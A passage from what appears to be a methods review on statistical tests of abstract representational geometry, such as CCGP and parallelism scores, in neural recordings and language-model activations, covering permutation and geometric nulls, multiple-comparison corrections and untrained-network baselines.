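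The study used word2vec vectors and 40 relations with about 50 word pairs each. Its offset concentration score is the average cosine between a relation's difference vectors, which is PS with a fixed pairing. Its pairing consistency score is the probability that the cosine between the difference vectors of two true pairs exceeds that of two re-matched pairs, so chance is 0.5.

| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, re-matched pairs | Pairing consistency |
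|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as singular and plural | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation of one word from another | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic, such as country and capital | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical, such as synonyms and antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Pairs of random words had an average cosine of 0.000, so every row would look strong against a random baseline. But for encyclopedic relations, 86 percent of the parallelism remains after re-matching, so most of it reflects the difference between two groups of words. The inflections are much better evidence of a consistent relation.

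With eight conditions, re-matching gives 24 pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. Re-matching works only for a PS with a fixed pairing. The original PS takes the best of the 24 pairings, so it is the same after every shuffle. CCGP doesn't change either, because it depends only on which conditions are on each side.

Re-matching tests whether the other variables keep their arrangement when the context changes, which is part of what a factorized geometry requires. Failing the test is not evidence against abstraction. If the conditions form two tight clusters, one per context, every pairing gives nearly parallel directions, so the true pairing has no advantage, but one linear rule still reads out context in every condition. If the conditions form a square, the true pairing has a PS of 1 and the crossed pairing a PS of 0.

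### Conditions are the units

A permutation test is valid if the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reassigning them leaves the probability distribution of the data unchanged. The labels of individual prompts are not exchangeable when the question is whether context organizes the conditions. Two prompts from "context 1, response left, outcome high" resemble each other for many reasons besides context, and would do so even if the eight condition centroids were placed at random. The labels of all prompts in a condition therefore have to be reassigned together.

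Eight conditions can be relabelled in 40,320 ways, but these produce only 35 different dichotomies and therefore 35 scores. If context has the highest score, its p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest possible. With four conditions there are only three dichotomies, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3. Adding a thousand prompts per condition would locate the centroids more precisely but would not change either limit.

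The p-value for a single variable may not get as low as 1/35. If context, response and outcome form a perfect cube, all three have a CCGP of 1, so the p-value for each is 3/35, or 0.086. Testing the three together can give a lower p-value. Eight points can be labelled as a 2 × 2 × 2 design in 840 distinct ways (8! = 40,320 assignments, divided by the 48 ways of swapping values or reordering variables). On a cube, only the true labelling gives three scores of 1, so the p-value for their sum is 1/840.

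Whole conditions are not exchangeable either if another variable is known to shift the centroids. For instance, the response could have a large effect in a layer close to the output. A safer test swaps the two context labels only within pairs of conditions that share a response and an outcome. Four pairs give 16 combinations of swaps but only eight scores, because reversing all the labels leaves the dichotomy unchanged.

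| Conditions | Smallest p-value, free relabelling | Smallest p-value, swaps within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

A study that wants to use the safer test at the 5 percent level needs at least 12 conditions.

Schütt and colleagues make a related point in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which covers comparing brains and models by the distances between their responses to a set of stimuli. Conclusions about new stimuli require treating the stimuli as a random sample from a larger population, for example by repeatedly redrawing them with replacement. Variation across subjects alone is not enough. When a stimulus is drawn more than once, the method leaves out the distance between its copies. Redrawing conditions for CCGP would need the same care, because a copy of a training condition in the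 test set would turn the score back into ordinary decoding accuracy.

The eight cells of a 2 × 2 × 2 design include every combination, so they are not a sample, but the material that fills them can vary. Zeng and Wang draw new made-up words for every session of their game, average each session's scores over 50 random selections of trials, and treat each session as one replicate. This is a sound way to get more replicates, but the conclusions extend only to what changes between sessions, so thirty sessions with one template can't show whether a result holds for other templates.

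The main comparison is between sessions in which a model applied the new rules to words it had not yet seen since the switch and sessions in which it did not. The null shuffles these two labels across all sessions, which come from 11 models of very different sizes. Sessions from the same model are probably more alike than sessions from different models. Larger models also showed this inference more often (the correlation with log size was 0.83), and context was easier to decode from them. A difference between the two groups could therefore partly reflect model size. Shuffling the labels only within each model would remove that explanation.

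### Why the other dichotomies are not noise

Relabelling whole conditions amounts to ranking the context dichotomy among all 35 dichotomies. Bernardi and colleagues warn against treating the other 34 scores as a sample of what chance produces, because the dichotomies overlap and all describe the same eight points.

The average CCGP over the 35 dichotomies is exactly 0.5 for any data, so a high score for one dichotomy has to be balanced by low scores for others. If the two held-out conditions in any split trade sides, the result is a split of a different dichotomy with the same training data and therefore the same classifier. Every test trial the classifier got right now counts as wrong, and vice versa, so the two accuracies add up to 1. All 560 splits pair off in this way, which makes the overall average 0.5.

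This is clearest in the square, where context and value each have a CCGP of 0.75 and the exclusive-or has 0 in every split, so the three average 0.5. The 0 results from the same regular arrangement that makes the other two scores high, not from chance.

Suppose there are eight conditions, many units and little noise. Suppose also that context shifts the centroids by a fixed vector and that each centroid has its own random deviation. Context is then the only variable that organizes the centroids.

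| Dichotomy | How many | CCGP |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 | 1 |
| Agrees with context on six of the eight conditions | 16 | 0.75 |
| Agrees with context on four | 18 | 0.25 on average |

The 0.75 comes from dichotomies that swap one condition of each context. In 9 of the 16 splits, both swapped conditions are in the training set, where the other four outnumber them, so the classifier gets both test conditions right. In 6 splits, it is tested on one swapped condition and gets only that one wrong. In the last split, it is tested on both swapped conditions and gets both wrong.

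A trial shuffle would lead a researcher to wrongly classify all 16 overlapping dichotomies as abstract, although their scores come only from their overlap with context. A researcher who instead used the spread of the other 34 scores as the null would find context barely significant despite its perfect score, because it is only about two standard deviations above their mean. The 35 scores are still useful for showing which variables stand out, which is how Bernardi and colleagues use them. They had registered their interest in context, value and action in advance.

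### Reading scores below chance

A CCGP well below 0.5 indicates structure, but not necessarily in the variable being tested. In the example above, 18 dichotomies average 0.25 only because they are unrelated to the one variable that matters. The low context scores in the lower layers of Zeng and Wang's models may have a similar cause.

Chericoni and colleagues give their low scores a stronger interpretation. When two prey were on the screen, the patient chased one and left the other. A classifier trained on the avatar's position scored 0.32 when tested on the other prey's position, and one trained on the chased prey's position scored 0.26. The study attributes these scores to an inverted axis, meaning that the two maps are generalizable but reversed.

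The scores indicate a reversal, since swapping "left" and "right" for the other prey would turn 0.32 into 0.68 and 0.26 into 0.74. But a fixed linear rule for position fails, so by the operational definition position is not in an abstract format across these agents. Any readout of the prey's position would first need information about whether the patient was chasing it.

The reversal may not involve a map of the other prey. The activity for the avatar and for both prey comes from the same recordings, sorted by a different position each time. Suppose the neurons encode only the avatar's side of the screen, and the other prey is on the opposite side 60 percent of the time. When that prey is on the left, the avatar is usually on the right, so the average activity shifts a fifth of the way from the midpoint to the "avatar right" pattern. A classifier trained on the avatar would score below chance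 on the other prey. It would score above chance on the chased prey, because the avatar tends to be near it.

The study fitted single-neuron regression models that allow for correlated positions and found that 19 percent of the neurons tracked the other prey, so some of the signal may be real. But the CCGP analysis used plain average firing rates at each position. Repeating it on moments chosen so that the avatar and the other prey are on the same side half the time would show whether the score comes from tuning to the other prey or from the correlation between the positions. The label shuffle can't separate these explanations because it removes the effects of both.

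The p-values for low scores also need checking. A classifier trained on the patients' gaze scored 0.44 on the other prey, with a reported p-value of 0.98. That looks like the share of shuffled scores above 0.44. For scores below chance, the study's stated rule is to count the shuffled scores that are lower, which would give about 0.02.

### Correcting for dichotomies, layers and positions

Testing 35 dichotomies in 32 layers at two token positions requires 2,240 tests. If no variable had any effect, about 112 would be significant at the 5 percent level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It doesn't work for relabelled conditions because their smallest possible p-value is 1/35. Testing context alone in 32 layers would raise that to 0.91.

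The maximum-statistic method, common in brain imaging, avoids this loss:

1. Compute the score for context in every layer and at every position, and keep the highest.
2. Relabel the conditions in the same way everywhere, recompute all the scores, and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat for all 35 dichotomies and find the rank of the real maximum among the 35 maxima.

The smallest possible p-value is still 1/35, regardless of the number of layers. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, and the method accounts for this because each relabelling applies to all layers at once. If chance scores vary more in some layers than in others, the most variable layers will dominate the maximum, so each layer's scores should first be standardized by the mean and spread of its own null.

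Relabelling the conditions cannot test whether any of the 35 dichotomies is abstract, because it only reorders the dichotomies and leaves their maximum score unchanged. Testing this requires a null that changes the geometry.

Zeng and Wang correct across the 35 dichotomies with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank to give a q-value. In the higher layers, CCGP for context was 0.155 higher in sessions with inference (q = 0.000219). The smallest p-value possible with their 10,000 shuffles is about 0.0001, and 35 × 0.0001 / 16 is 0.000219, so at least 16 of the 35 dichotomies must have had p-values at or very near that minimum. We would expect this if a single variable had become stronger, because a rise in CCGP for context also raises it for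 the overlapping dichotomies and lowers it for the rest. The q-value is therefore small partly because the dichotomies overlap, and it does not represent 16 separate findings.

The procedure's usual guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but when CCGP scores must average 0.5, some must fall as others rise. A version that holds under any dependence multiplies the q-values by about 4.1 for 35 tests. The higher-layer result would easily remain significant after this correction, but the difference in CCGP for context before the current word appears, which has a q-value of 0.042, would not.

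No correction accounts for choices that the shuffle leaves out. If a researcher picks the best layer using the real labels and then shuffles only in that layer, the null scores don't include the increase that comes from picking the best layer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much a fitting procedure can contribute to an effect. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. A direction fitted to the activations recovered which answer the sentence had named, and editing the activations along that direction changed the model's explanation of its choice. The effect was clearly larger than for a random direction with matched geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and repeated the same fitting procedure, the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the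 effect.

Here the label shuffle was the stricter control, the opposite of what happens with CCGP. This is probably because a direction fitted to shuffled labels is still built from the model's own activations, so edits along it tend to affect the model whatever the labels were. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer using a separate set of questions before running the test, to keep that choice from favouring the result.

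## Geometric nulls that keep conditions separable

A geometric null gives the conditions new positions but keeps them distinct, so a linear classifier can still tell them apart. By contrast, shuffling trials merges the conditions, and relabelling whole conditions leaves every centroid in place. Researchers use a geometric null to test whether a layer that separates the conditions also arranges them more regularly than random placement would.

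All geometric nulls destroy the relations between conditions, but they preserve different properties of the layer, and what a significant result means depends on which ones. If a null doesn't preserve an ordinary property that raises CCGP or PS, such as low effective dimension, a researcher can mistake the effect of that property for abstraction.

### Random centroids with the recorded noise

Bernardi and colleagues build each null dataset for CCGP as follows:

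1. Draw eight new centroids from a Gaussian distribution that has the same variance in every direction.
2. Rescale them so that their total variance equals that of the real centroids.
3. Move each condition's noise cloud to its new centroid and shuffle the neuron labels within the cloud, using a different order for each condition.
4. Train and test the classifiers exactly as on the real data.

Repeating this many times gives a distribution of chance scores. PS depends only on the centroids, so it needs only the first two steps.

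The third step rotates each cloud around its centroid. A long, thin cloud stays long and thin, but it no longer points the same way as the clouds of other conditions. Bernardi and colleagues could have put identical round clouds around all the centroids, but training on those trials would have been essentially equivalent to training on the centroids alone.

A CCGP far outside the null distribution lets us reject the hypothesis that the conditions lie at random positions with no preferred direction. Under this hypothesis, the total variance is the same as in the data and the noise has a similar shape.

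### Rotating or permuting each condition

Instead of drawing new centroids, a researcher can rotate the real ones. Rotating each cloud around its own centroid would not be enough, because the centroids would stay where they are and PS would not change. The rotation has to be around the overall mean μ, and it has to move a condition's centroid and noise together. For each condition c, the researcher draws a random rotation matrix Q_c and replaces every trial x with

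μ + Q_c (x − μ)

This preserves each centroid's distance from the overall mean and the shape of its noise, but the angles between centroids become random.

Permuting the features is a cheaper version of the same idea. Zeng and Wang use it for both CCGP and PS. They store the sampled trials of condition c in a matrix X_c with one row per trial and one column per feature, and reorder the columns:

X_c⁰ = X_c[:, π_c]

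Here π_c is a random permutation of the columns, shared by all trials within a condition but different across conditions. It preserves the list of per-dimension marginal statistics but assigns them to different dimensions in each condition. Zeng and Wang describe this more loosely as preserving the marginal statistics of each dimension.

Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, also permuted the axes separately for each condition. They recorded neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys while a visual cue signaled whether to choose the same target as on the previous trial or to switch. The four cues were two rectangles and two squares, with one "stay" cue and one "shift" cue of each shape. The team generated 100 null datasets and treated CCGP within two standard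 deviations of 0.5 as chance.

The two monkeys performed equally well, but their neural geometry differed. While the cue was on the screen, the first monkey's CCGP was high for the cue's shape but at chance for the rule, even though a classifier could decode the rule. The second monkey's CCGP was highest for the rule and at chance for shape. This difference led Fascianelli and colleagues to re-examine the reaction times, which depended mainly on shape in the first monkey and on the rule in the second. Two animals are too few to establish a general link between geometry and behaviour, but the reaction times are behavioural evidence that the difference in CCGP was meaningful.

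### How permuting features lowers the threshold for PS

Permuting features can make an unremarkable PS look highly significant. Take four centroids in a space with 1,000 coordinates, where all but the first three coordinates are 0:

| Condition | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, rewarded | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Context 1, unrewarded | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Context 2, rewarded | −1 | 0 | 1 |
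| Context 2, unrewarded | −5 | 0 | −1 |

Pairing the conditions by reward gives context the coding directions (6, 1, −1) and (6, −1, 1). Their cosine is 34/38, so the PS for context is 0.89. The PS for value is 0.80. Both scores are high because the first coordinate carries 93 percent of the variance and the centroids nearly lie on a line.

Permuting the features usually moves the dominant value of each condition to a different coordinate. Each coding direction is then zero wherever the other is non-zero, so the two are perpendicular. This fails only if two conditions have non-zero values in the same coordinate, which can happen in 24 ways, each with a probability of 1/1,000. PS is therefore exactly 0 in about 98 percent of the permuted datasets. This puts the 95th percentile of the null at 0, so the observed 0.89 looks extraordinary.

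A better null keeps every value in its coordinate and flips its sign at random, independently for each condition and coordinate, so the first coordinate still dominates. The example has eight non-zero values, which give 256 equally likely sign patterns. Of these, 104 give a PS of at least 0.89, so the p-value is 0.41.

The same contrast holds in general. If x and y are vectors whose coordinates average to 0, the cosine between them after a random permutation has a standard deviation of exactly

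1/√(n − 1)

where n is the number of coordinates. It makes no difference whether the variance is spread over all of them or concentrated in one. After random sign flips, the standard deviation is

√(Σ xₖ² yₖ²) / (|x| |y|)

which is about 1/√D, where D is the effective dimension. Sign flips therefore preserve the property that makes PS vary by chance, and permutations remove it. The flips have to be made in principal-component coordinates, since a dominant direction in a real layer is usually a pattern across many units, and flipping the signs of single units would break it up. To compute CCGP as well, the researcher flips the whole column of a condition's trials, which keeps the noise along each component.

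Permuting features has the same flaw as shuffling each unit separately. With eight conditions, 1,000 coordinates and an effective dimension of 10, a PS threshold set two standard deviations above the null mean is about 0.03 for permuted features and 0.33 for flipped signs.

Averaging over many sessions does not solve the problem, because it does not remove the upward shift that PS gets from taking the best pairing. Zeng and Wang compare the mean score of a group of sessions with the mean of one null score per session, which greatly reduces the spread of the null. In this example, the shift is about 0.09 at the real effective dimension but 0.01 in the permuted data, so with enough sessions a group mean of 0.05 would be significant even though it is below chance. The PS they report for context before the current word appears is 0.6 to 0.7, which is high enough to pass either threshold.

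### Shared means and dominant directions in transformers

Transformer activations often share a large vector across prompts, and a few directions often carry much of the variance. Either property can cause problems for a geometric null.

If the researcher permutes features without first subtracting the mean, each condition gets a differently scrambled copy of the shared vector. Suppose the shared vector is ten times as long as a typical centroid's deviation from the mean, its coordinates average to 0, and the centroids' standard deviation along a typical direction is 0.3 times that of the noise. Scrambling raises this ratio to about 3, so the null conditions are much easier to tell apart than the real ones. The standard deviation of null CCGP rises from 0.05 to 0.18, which makes the test for CCGP too strict. The test for PS is still too lenient because the null coding directions are nearly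 perpendicular.

Random centroids avoid this problem because their spread matches that of the real centroids around their mean. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally subtracts the mean too, but PCA is optional in Zeng and Wang's procedure. The mean also matters for firing rates, since some neurons are more active than others in every condition.

Dominant directions are a bigger problem for random centroids, which spread the variance of the real centroids over every direction in the layer. If the real centroids vary along only ten of 4,096 directions, spreading their variance can lower the standard deviation of null CCGP from roughly 0.17 to 0.02, as in the earlier calculation for chance scores. A score of 0.7 then appears to be ten standard deviations above chance, although it is only slightly more than one.

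Checking that the null conditions are separable would not reveal this error, because decoding accuracy in the null data would still be about 0.99. Choosing whichever of two nulls has the larger spread, as Bernardi and colleagues do, would not help either, because their other null, which shuffles the labels separately for each neuron, also loses the dominant directions.

The same pipeline can affect real and null data differently. Before training each CCGP classifier, Zeng and Wang divide every feature by its standard deviation in the training data. If they have applied PCA, this gives all components the same variance. In the permuted data, a single column contains a different component for each condition, so the division no longer equalizes the components. The real and null classifiers are therefore trained on data with different geometry. Rescaling the components before permuting them would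 remove the mismatch.

### Nulls that keep the covariance

Another remedy is to draw the null data from a Gaussian distribution with the layer's own covariance. When testing whether edits along one direction in a language model changed its explanations, Eftekharizadeh drew random vectors from a Gaussian with the covariance of the model's states at the edited position and scaled them to length 1.

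In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the component along a covariance-matched random direction removed about 1.9 times as much of the state as erasing it along the direction under test. This is probably because vectors drawn this way lean towards the directions in which the states vary most, where there is more to remove. Eftekharizadeh measured the size of each edit rather than assume that vectors of equal length would produce equal edits. Studies of CCGP should similarly report the decoding accuracy, effective dimension and noise level of their null data alongside those of the real data.

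To adapt the method to CCGP and PS:

1. Subtract the overall mean and estimate a covariance matrix.
2. Draw eight centroids from a Gaussian with that covariance, and rescale them to the total variance of the real centroids.
3. Add each condition's recorded noise to its new centroid without rotating it.
4. Recompute all the scores, and repeat.

Choosing the data for the covariance is difficult. The eight real centroids vary along at most seven directions, so using them would set the threshold for PS at about 0.4, even in a layer where conditions could vary along thousands of directions.

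The centroids also contain the effect under test. If they form two tight clusters, one per context, the difference between contexts accounts for nearly all of their variance, and the null centroids lie close to a line. On a line, 40 percent of random labellings give a PS of 1, so no PS can be significant. CCGP is still usable, because a random order of eight points on a line puts the two contexts on opposite sides only one time in 35. Sign flips work for both scores because they keep each centroid's distance from the mean, and only two of the 256 sign patterns along the dominant direction put the two contexts on opposite sides.

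Subtracting the context difference before estimating the covariance overcorrects. If prompt length dominates the layer and happens to differ between the contexts, the subtraction removes part of the length direction from the null, even though that direction produced the high score.

The covariance of trials within conditions is usually a better choice. The null should include the directions that dominate this covariance, since they are general properties of the layer, and leave out those that appear only when the context changes, since they are part of the effect to be explained. This works only if the prompts within a condition vary enough. Prompts that differ in a single made-up word will show very few of the directions in which the layer can vary.

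Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they compare activity over time. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that if neural activity had only one dimension, its representation of a variable would be identical at all times, so stability would be uninformative. Activity that changes slowly also looks stable. Shuffling time points or conditions preserves only the dimensionality or only the smoothness, and the study's goal was a null that preserves both.

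Elsayed and Cunningham developed a general method for this purpose. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes it as a test of whether a pattern in population activity goes beyond what simpler features of the data would predict. The researcher arranges the data in a three-way table of times, neurons and conditions, and calculates the means and covariances along each dimension. The method then finds the highest-entropy probability distribution that matches these values on average, meaning the one with the least additional structure. Random draws from that distribution serve as null data.

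*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three versions of the null data, which keep the covariance across times, across times and neurons, or across times, neurons and stimuli. The strictest version, which keeps all three, suits studies of rotational dynamics, in which a pattern of population activity rotates over time. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* notes that such rotations depend on interactions between neurons, conditions and time, which the null data lack.

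The strictest version would be useless for CCGP and PS, however. With a single time point, the covariance across conditions consists of the inner products between centroids, apart from small corrections for the means. Write G(a, b) for the inner product of centroids a and b. The agreement between two coding vectors is then

(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂) = G(a₁, a₂) − G(a₁, b₂) − G(b₁, a₂) + G(b₁, b₂)

The vectors' lengths follow from G in the same way, so G determines PS completely. If a null preserves G on average, its scores scatter around the observed score, so even a perfect cube would not be significant. A test of abstraction should therefore preserve the covariance across units but not the covariance across conditions.

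| Null | Centroids' distances from the mean | Directions in which centroids vary | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random centroids | Total variance only | All equally likely | Keeps its shape but not its orientation |
| Random rotation | Kept for each condition | All equally likely | Keeps its shape and its angle to its own centroid |
| Permuted features | Kept for each condition if the data are centred | Scattered over all coordinates | Keeps its shape and its angle to its own centroid |
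| Flipped signs of principal components | Kept for each condition | Dominant components stay dominant | Keeps its variance along each component |
| Gaussian with the layer's covariance | Total variance only | Dominant directions stay dominant | Unchanged |

A test against a stricter null has less power, especially when there are few dimensions. In the study of motor cortex and feedback control, rotations in the neural population were significant, but not when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. Layers of a language model can likewise differ in significance because they differ in effective dimension.

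### A null that is perfectly factorized

Bernardi and colleagues also tested the opposite hypothesis, that the geometry is completely regular. They placed eight centroids at the corners of a cuboid, with context, value and action along its three sides, and rotated it at random in a space with one axis per neuron. They then adjusted its side lengths until CCGP for the three variables matched the recorded values on average, and sampled 10,000 trials per condition with equal noise in all directions.

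When the null matches CCGP, the test can use the decoding accuracy averaged over all 35 balanced dichotomies, which Bernardi and colleagues call the shattering dimensionality. For a cuboid, this average cannot exceed 31/35, or 0.886, however small the noise. A flat boundary can perfectly separate only seven of the dichotomies, three that divide opposite faces and four that divide one corner and its three neighbours from the rest. The best linear classifier gets seven of the eight corners right for 24 of the others, and six for the remaining four.

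In the window before the image, the recorded averages were 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Each was higher than in any of the 100 cuboid datasets generated for that area, by more than ten standard deviations of the cuboid values. After the image appeared, the averages were 0.88 to 0.89, about as high as a noiseless cuboid allows and again significantly higher than in the tuned cuboids.

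Bernardi and colleagues therefore rejected perfect factorization. This is consistent with their finding that context and value were in an abstract format before the image appeared, because a distorted cuboid can also have a high CCGP.

The result from the earlier window depends partly on the noise model. Elongated noise can lower CCGP by tilting a classifier's boundary, but the null can match a low CCGP only by shortening the cuboid's sides, which also lowers decoding accuracy. A larger cuboid with real noise might therefore fit the data better. This objection is weaker for the later window, when the average was close to the cuboid's limit but CCGP for context was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

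Studies that describe a language model's geometry as factorized or disentangled could run the same test. Finding far more decodable dichotomies than a cuboid allows would count against the claim, even if CCGP and PS were high. But failing to reject the cuboid would not prove factorization, particularly if noisy data or few prompts made the test weak.

### Why lexical structure passes every geometric null

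Random placement, like every other geometric null, gives each condition a new position independently of the others. This removes anything the conditions had in common, so it removes the effects of shared words, a shared output word or a slow drift in activity along with any abstract structure. Even sign flips and Gaussian draws do this, although they keep the layer's dominant directions.

When a lexical score exceeds such a null, the arrangement really is more regular than random placement would produce, so the score is not a false positive. But the regularity comes from the words, and running more null datasets lowers the p-value without removing that confound.

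A more realistic covariance can't solve this problem. Testing whether the words alone explain the score requires comparison data that keep the relations the words create and leave out only the inference.

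## Baselines from word embeddings and untrained networks

A baseline network processes the same prompts as the model under study but lacks the learned computation being tested. Its scores include any parallel structure already in the prompts. Geometric nulls remove that structure because they scatter the trained model's activations. If the baseline scores as high as the trained layer, the layer's geometry is still regular, but the score is not evidence that the learned computation produced it.

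### How parallel directions survive random weights

A prompt can be represented as a vector c that counts how often each token in the vocabulary occurs in it. Replacing "Monday" with "Friday" lowers one entry of c by 1 and raises another by 1, whatever else the prompt contains. If this pair of words marks the variable in every condition, the count vectors have a PS of 1 before any weights act on them.

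Summing the prompt's word embeddings applies a linear map to c. A linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel unless it sends them to zero, so PS is still 1 even if the embeddings are random.

Random linear maps also roughly preserve geometry that is less regular. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published the key result in 1984. In a sharper form from later work, it states that for any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map A into k dimensions with

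(1 − ε) |x − y|² ≤ |Ax − Ay|² ≤ (1 + ε) |x − y|² for every pair of points x and y

as long as k ≥ 8 ln n / (ε² − 2ε³/3). The number of dimensions the points started in doesn't matter. A matrix of independent normal numbers with variance 1/k usually works. It multiplies the squared distance between two given points by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/k). The chance of a large error for one pair falls exponentially as k grows, while the number of pairs grows only as n².

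About 1,800 dimensions are enough to keep all 28 squared distances between eight centroids within 10 percent of their original values. Angles are just as stable. In a random layer with k units, a cosine of ρ between two directions changes by roughly (1 − ρ²)/√k, so with 4,096 units a cosine of 0.6 stays within about 0.01 of its original value.

### What a random nonlinearity does

Untrained networks are not linear, and their nonlinearities weaken parallelism. Take a wide layer with random weights, no biases and the ReLU function. For two inputs x and y at an angle θ, the inner product of the layer's two outputs is proportional to

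|x| |y| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

For the square formed by context and value, with its centre at the origin and its corners at distance 1 from it, the expression is π for a corner with itself, 1 for neighbouring corners and 0 for opposite corners. PS for context therefore falls from 1 in the input to (1 − 0)/(π − 1), or about 0.47.

The loss is much smaller if all the inputs share a large vector, as prompts with a common template do. The table gives PS after the random layer when the shared vector is perpendicular to the square.

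| Length of the shared vector | PS in the input | PS after the random layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.97 |

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves a general version for two binary variables. ReLU, leaky ReLU and the error function can reduce the magnitude of PS but never increase it. The proof assumes infinitely many units, normally distributed inputs to the nonlinearity and a symmetric arrangement of conditions. A very wide untrained layer meets the normality assumption automatically.

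The same effect appears in a trained model. Yang and colleagues replaced the nonlinearity in the last multi-layer perceptron of Gemma 4 E2B with the identity function. They measured parallelism for 18 bilingual concepts, such as the shift from an English word to its Spanish translation, using 80 word pairs for each. It rose for all 18, but linear probes' accuracy on new examples improved by only about one percentage point on average.

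CCGP is less sensitive than PS to a random nonlinearity. For the centred square with negligible noise, a classifier that learns context from the two rewarded corners still classifies both unrewarded corners correctly after the random layer, and the reverse split works equally well. The two splits that train on diagonally opposite corners are at chance both before and after the layer, so the average over all four splits stays at 0.75. An untrained layer can therefore halve the PS of its input without reducing CCGP.

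Stacking such layers lowers PS further, to 0.21 after five layers for the centred square. Transformers can avoid this loss because the residual stream carries the embeddings past every block. Untrained attention also spreads the embeddings to other positions. In a newly initialized transformer, the attention scores are usually small, so each position gives nearly equal weight to all the tokens before it. The last position then receives roughly the average of the prompt's transformed word vectors, including the cue word's.

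### What each baseline keeps

Word counts, untrained transformers and trained embeddings respond to different cues. The table gives the PS each would produce if the prompts for a variable's two values differed in only one way.

| Difference between the two values | Word counts | Untrained transformer | Trained embeddings, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word replaces the same other word in every condition | 1 | High | 1 |
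| A different weekday or month in every condition | 0 | Near 0 | Above 0 |
| The same two words trade places | No difference | High | No difference |

Weekdays have similar vectors only after training, so an untrained transformer does not represent their similarity. Averaged trained word embeddings do, but they ignore word order. An untrained transformer is sensitive to order because it adds a vector for each position and because earlier tokens influence more positions than later ones. If the same two words swap positions in every condition, the resulting shift in activations is nearly the same each time, so PS is high without any learning.

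A trained layer therefore has to beat both kinds of baseline. A stricter baseline combines the two by using a transformer with trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else. If the trained layer scores clearly higher than this hybrid, neither learned word similarity nor untrained mixing explains the difference.

The embeddings should come from the model itself, because a separate system such as word2vec also differs in its training text and method.

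Another baseline is the previous layer's score, which isolates what one block adds. This baseline can mislead at the last position of a prompt. If all prompts end with a colon, the embedding at that position is identical in every condition, so PS is undefined and a classifier performs at chance. A PS near 1 one layer later may mean only that attention has copied the cue word to the colon's position. The untrained transformer would show the same jump at that position.

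### Geometry that training builds

Researchers can most easily separate learned from inherited geometry when they design the input. Bernardi and colleagues did this with the digit network, whose inputs favoured no particular dichotomy. They chose parity and magnitude arbitrarily as the outputs and hypothesised that training on them would break the symmetry between the 35 dichotomies.

In two-dimensional maps of the distances between images, the pixels showed no organization by parity or magnitude. The digits separated by both variables in the first hidden layer, and more clearly in the second. Training is the obvious reason why only these two dichotomies had a CCGP above the null there, though 1 and 7 happen to look alike, which slightly favours parity, since both are odd, and works against magnitude. Measuring CCGP for the pixels and for the same network before training would quantify the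 gain.

The digit network was trained to output the two variables directly. Bernardi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a network on a simulation of the monkeys' task, where neither the input nor the output explicitly represented context. In a considerable fraction of training runs, the last layer still represented context in an abstract format. The geometry varied a lot between runs, so a single trained network would have been weak evidence either way.

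In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) also scored the input. They trained one network to scramble five continuous variables into a code with an effective dimension of about 190, in which only about 4 percent of units were active at a time. A second network received this code and learned several yes-or-no tasks, each of which split the space of the five variables with a random flat boundary.

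Their version of CCGP trains a classifier on one half of that space and tests it on the other, using a boundary that was not among the training tasks. Generalization was poor in the scrambled input but passed 90 percent in the network trained on eight tasks. With nine tasks, a stricter test that predicts a variable's value and not just its sign gave an r² above 0.8. With only one task, the network kept little besides the answer to that task, and classifiers for other variables did badly.

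The most useful control in this study is a network trained only on irrelevant tasks. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to one of two categories at random. Networks that learned only these grid tasks did not recover the five variables in an abstract format. Unlike a network with random weights, they had the same kind of training as the successful networks, so the difference comes from what they learned. When a network learned 15 ordinary tasks together with more than 45 grid tasks, its geometry stayed strongly abstract.

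The same pattern held for pictures of chairs and simple shapes. Position, size and rotation were not in an abstract format in the pixels or in a network pretrained to recognize objects, but they became abstract after further training on tasks that depended on them. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for recurrent networks. Decoders trained on three quadrants of the space reached a median r² of 0.96 in the fourth, compared with 0.97 for new examples from the other three.

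### The same final score from different histories

Yang and colleagues derive how much the input and the training targets each contribute in a simple case. Their network is linear, with one hidden layer and two binary variables. For any arrangement of the four conditions, let

ν = (1 − PS) / (1 + PS)

so ν is 0 when the coding directions are parallel and 1 when they are perpendicular. If νx describes the input and νy the targets, the hidden layer ends training with

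PS = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

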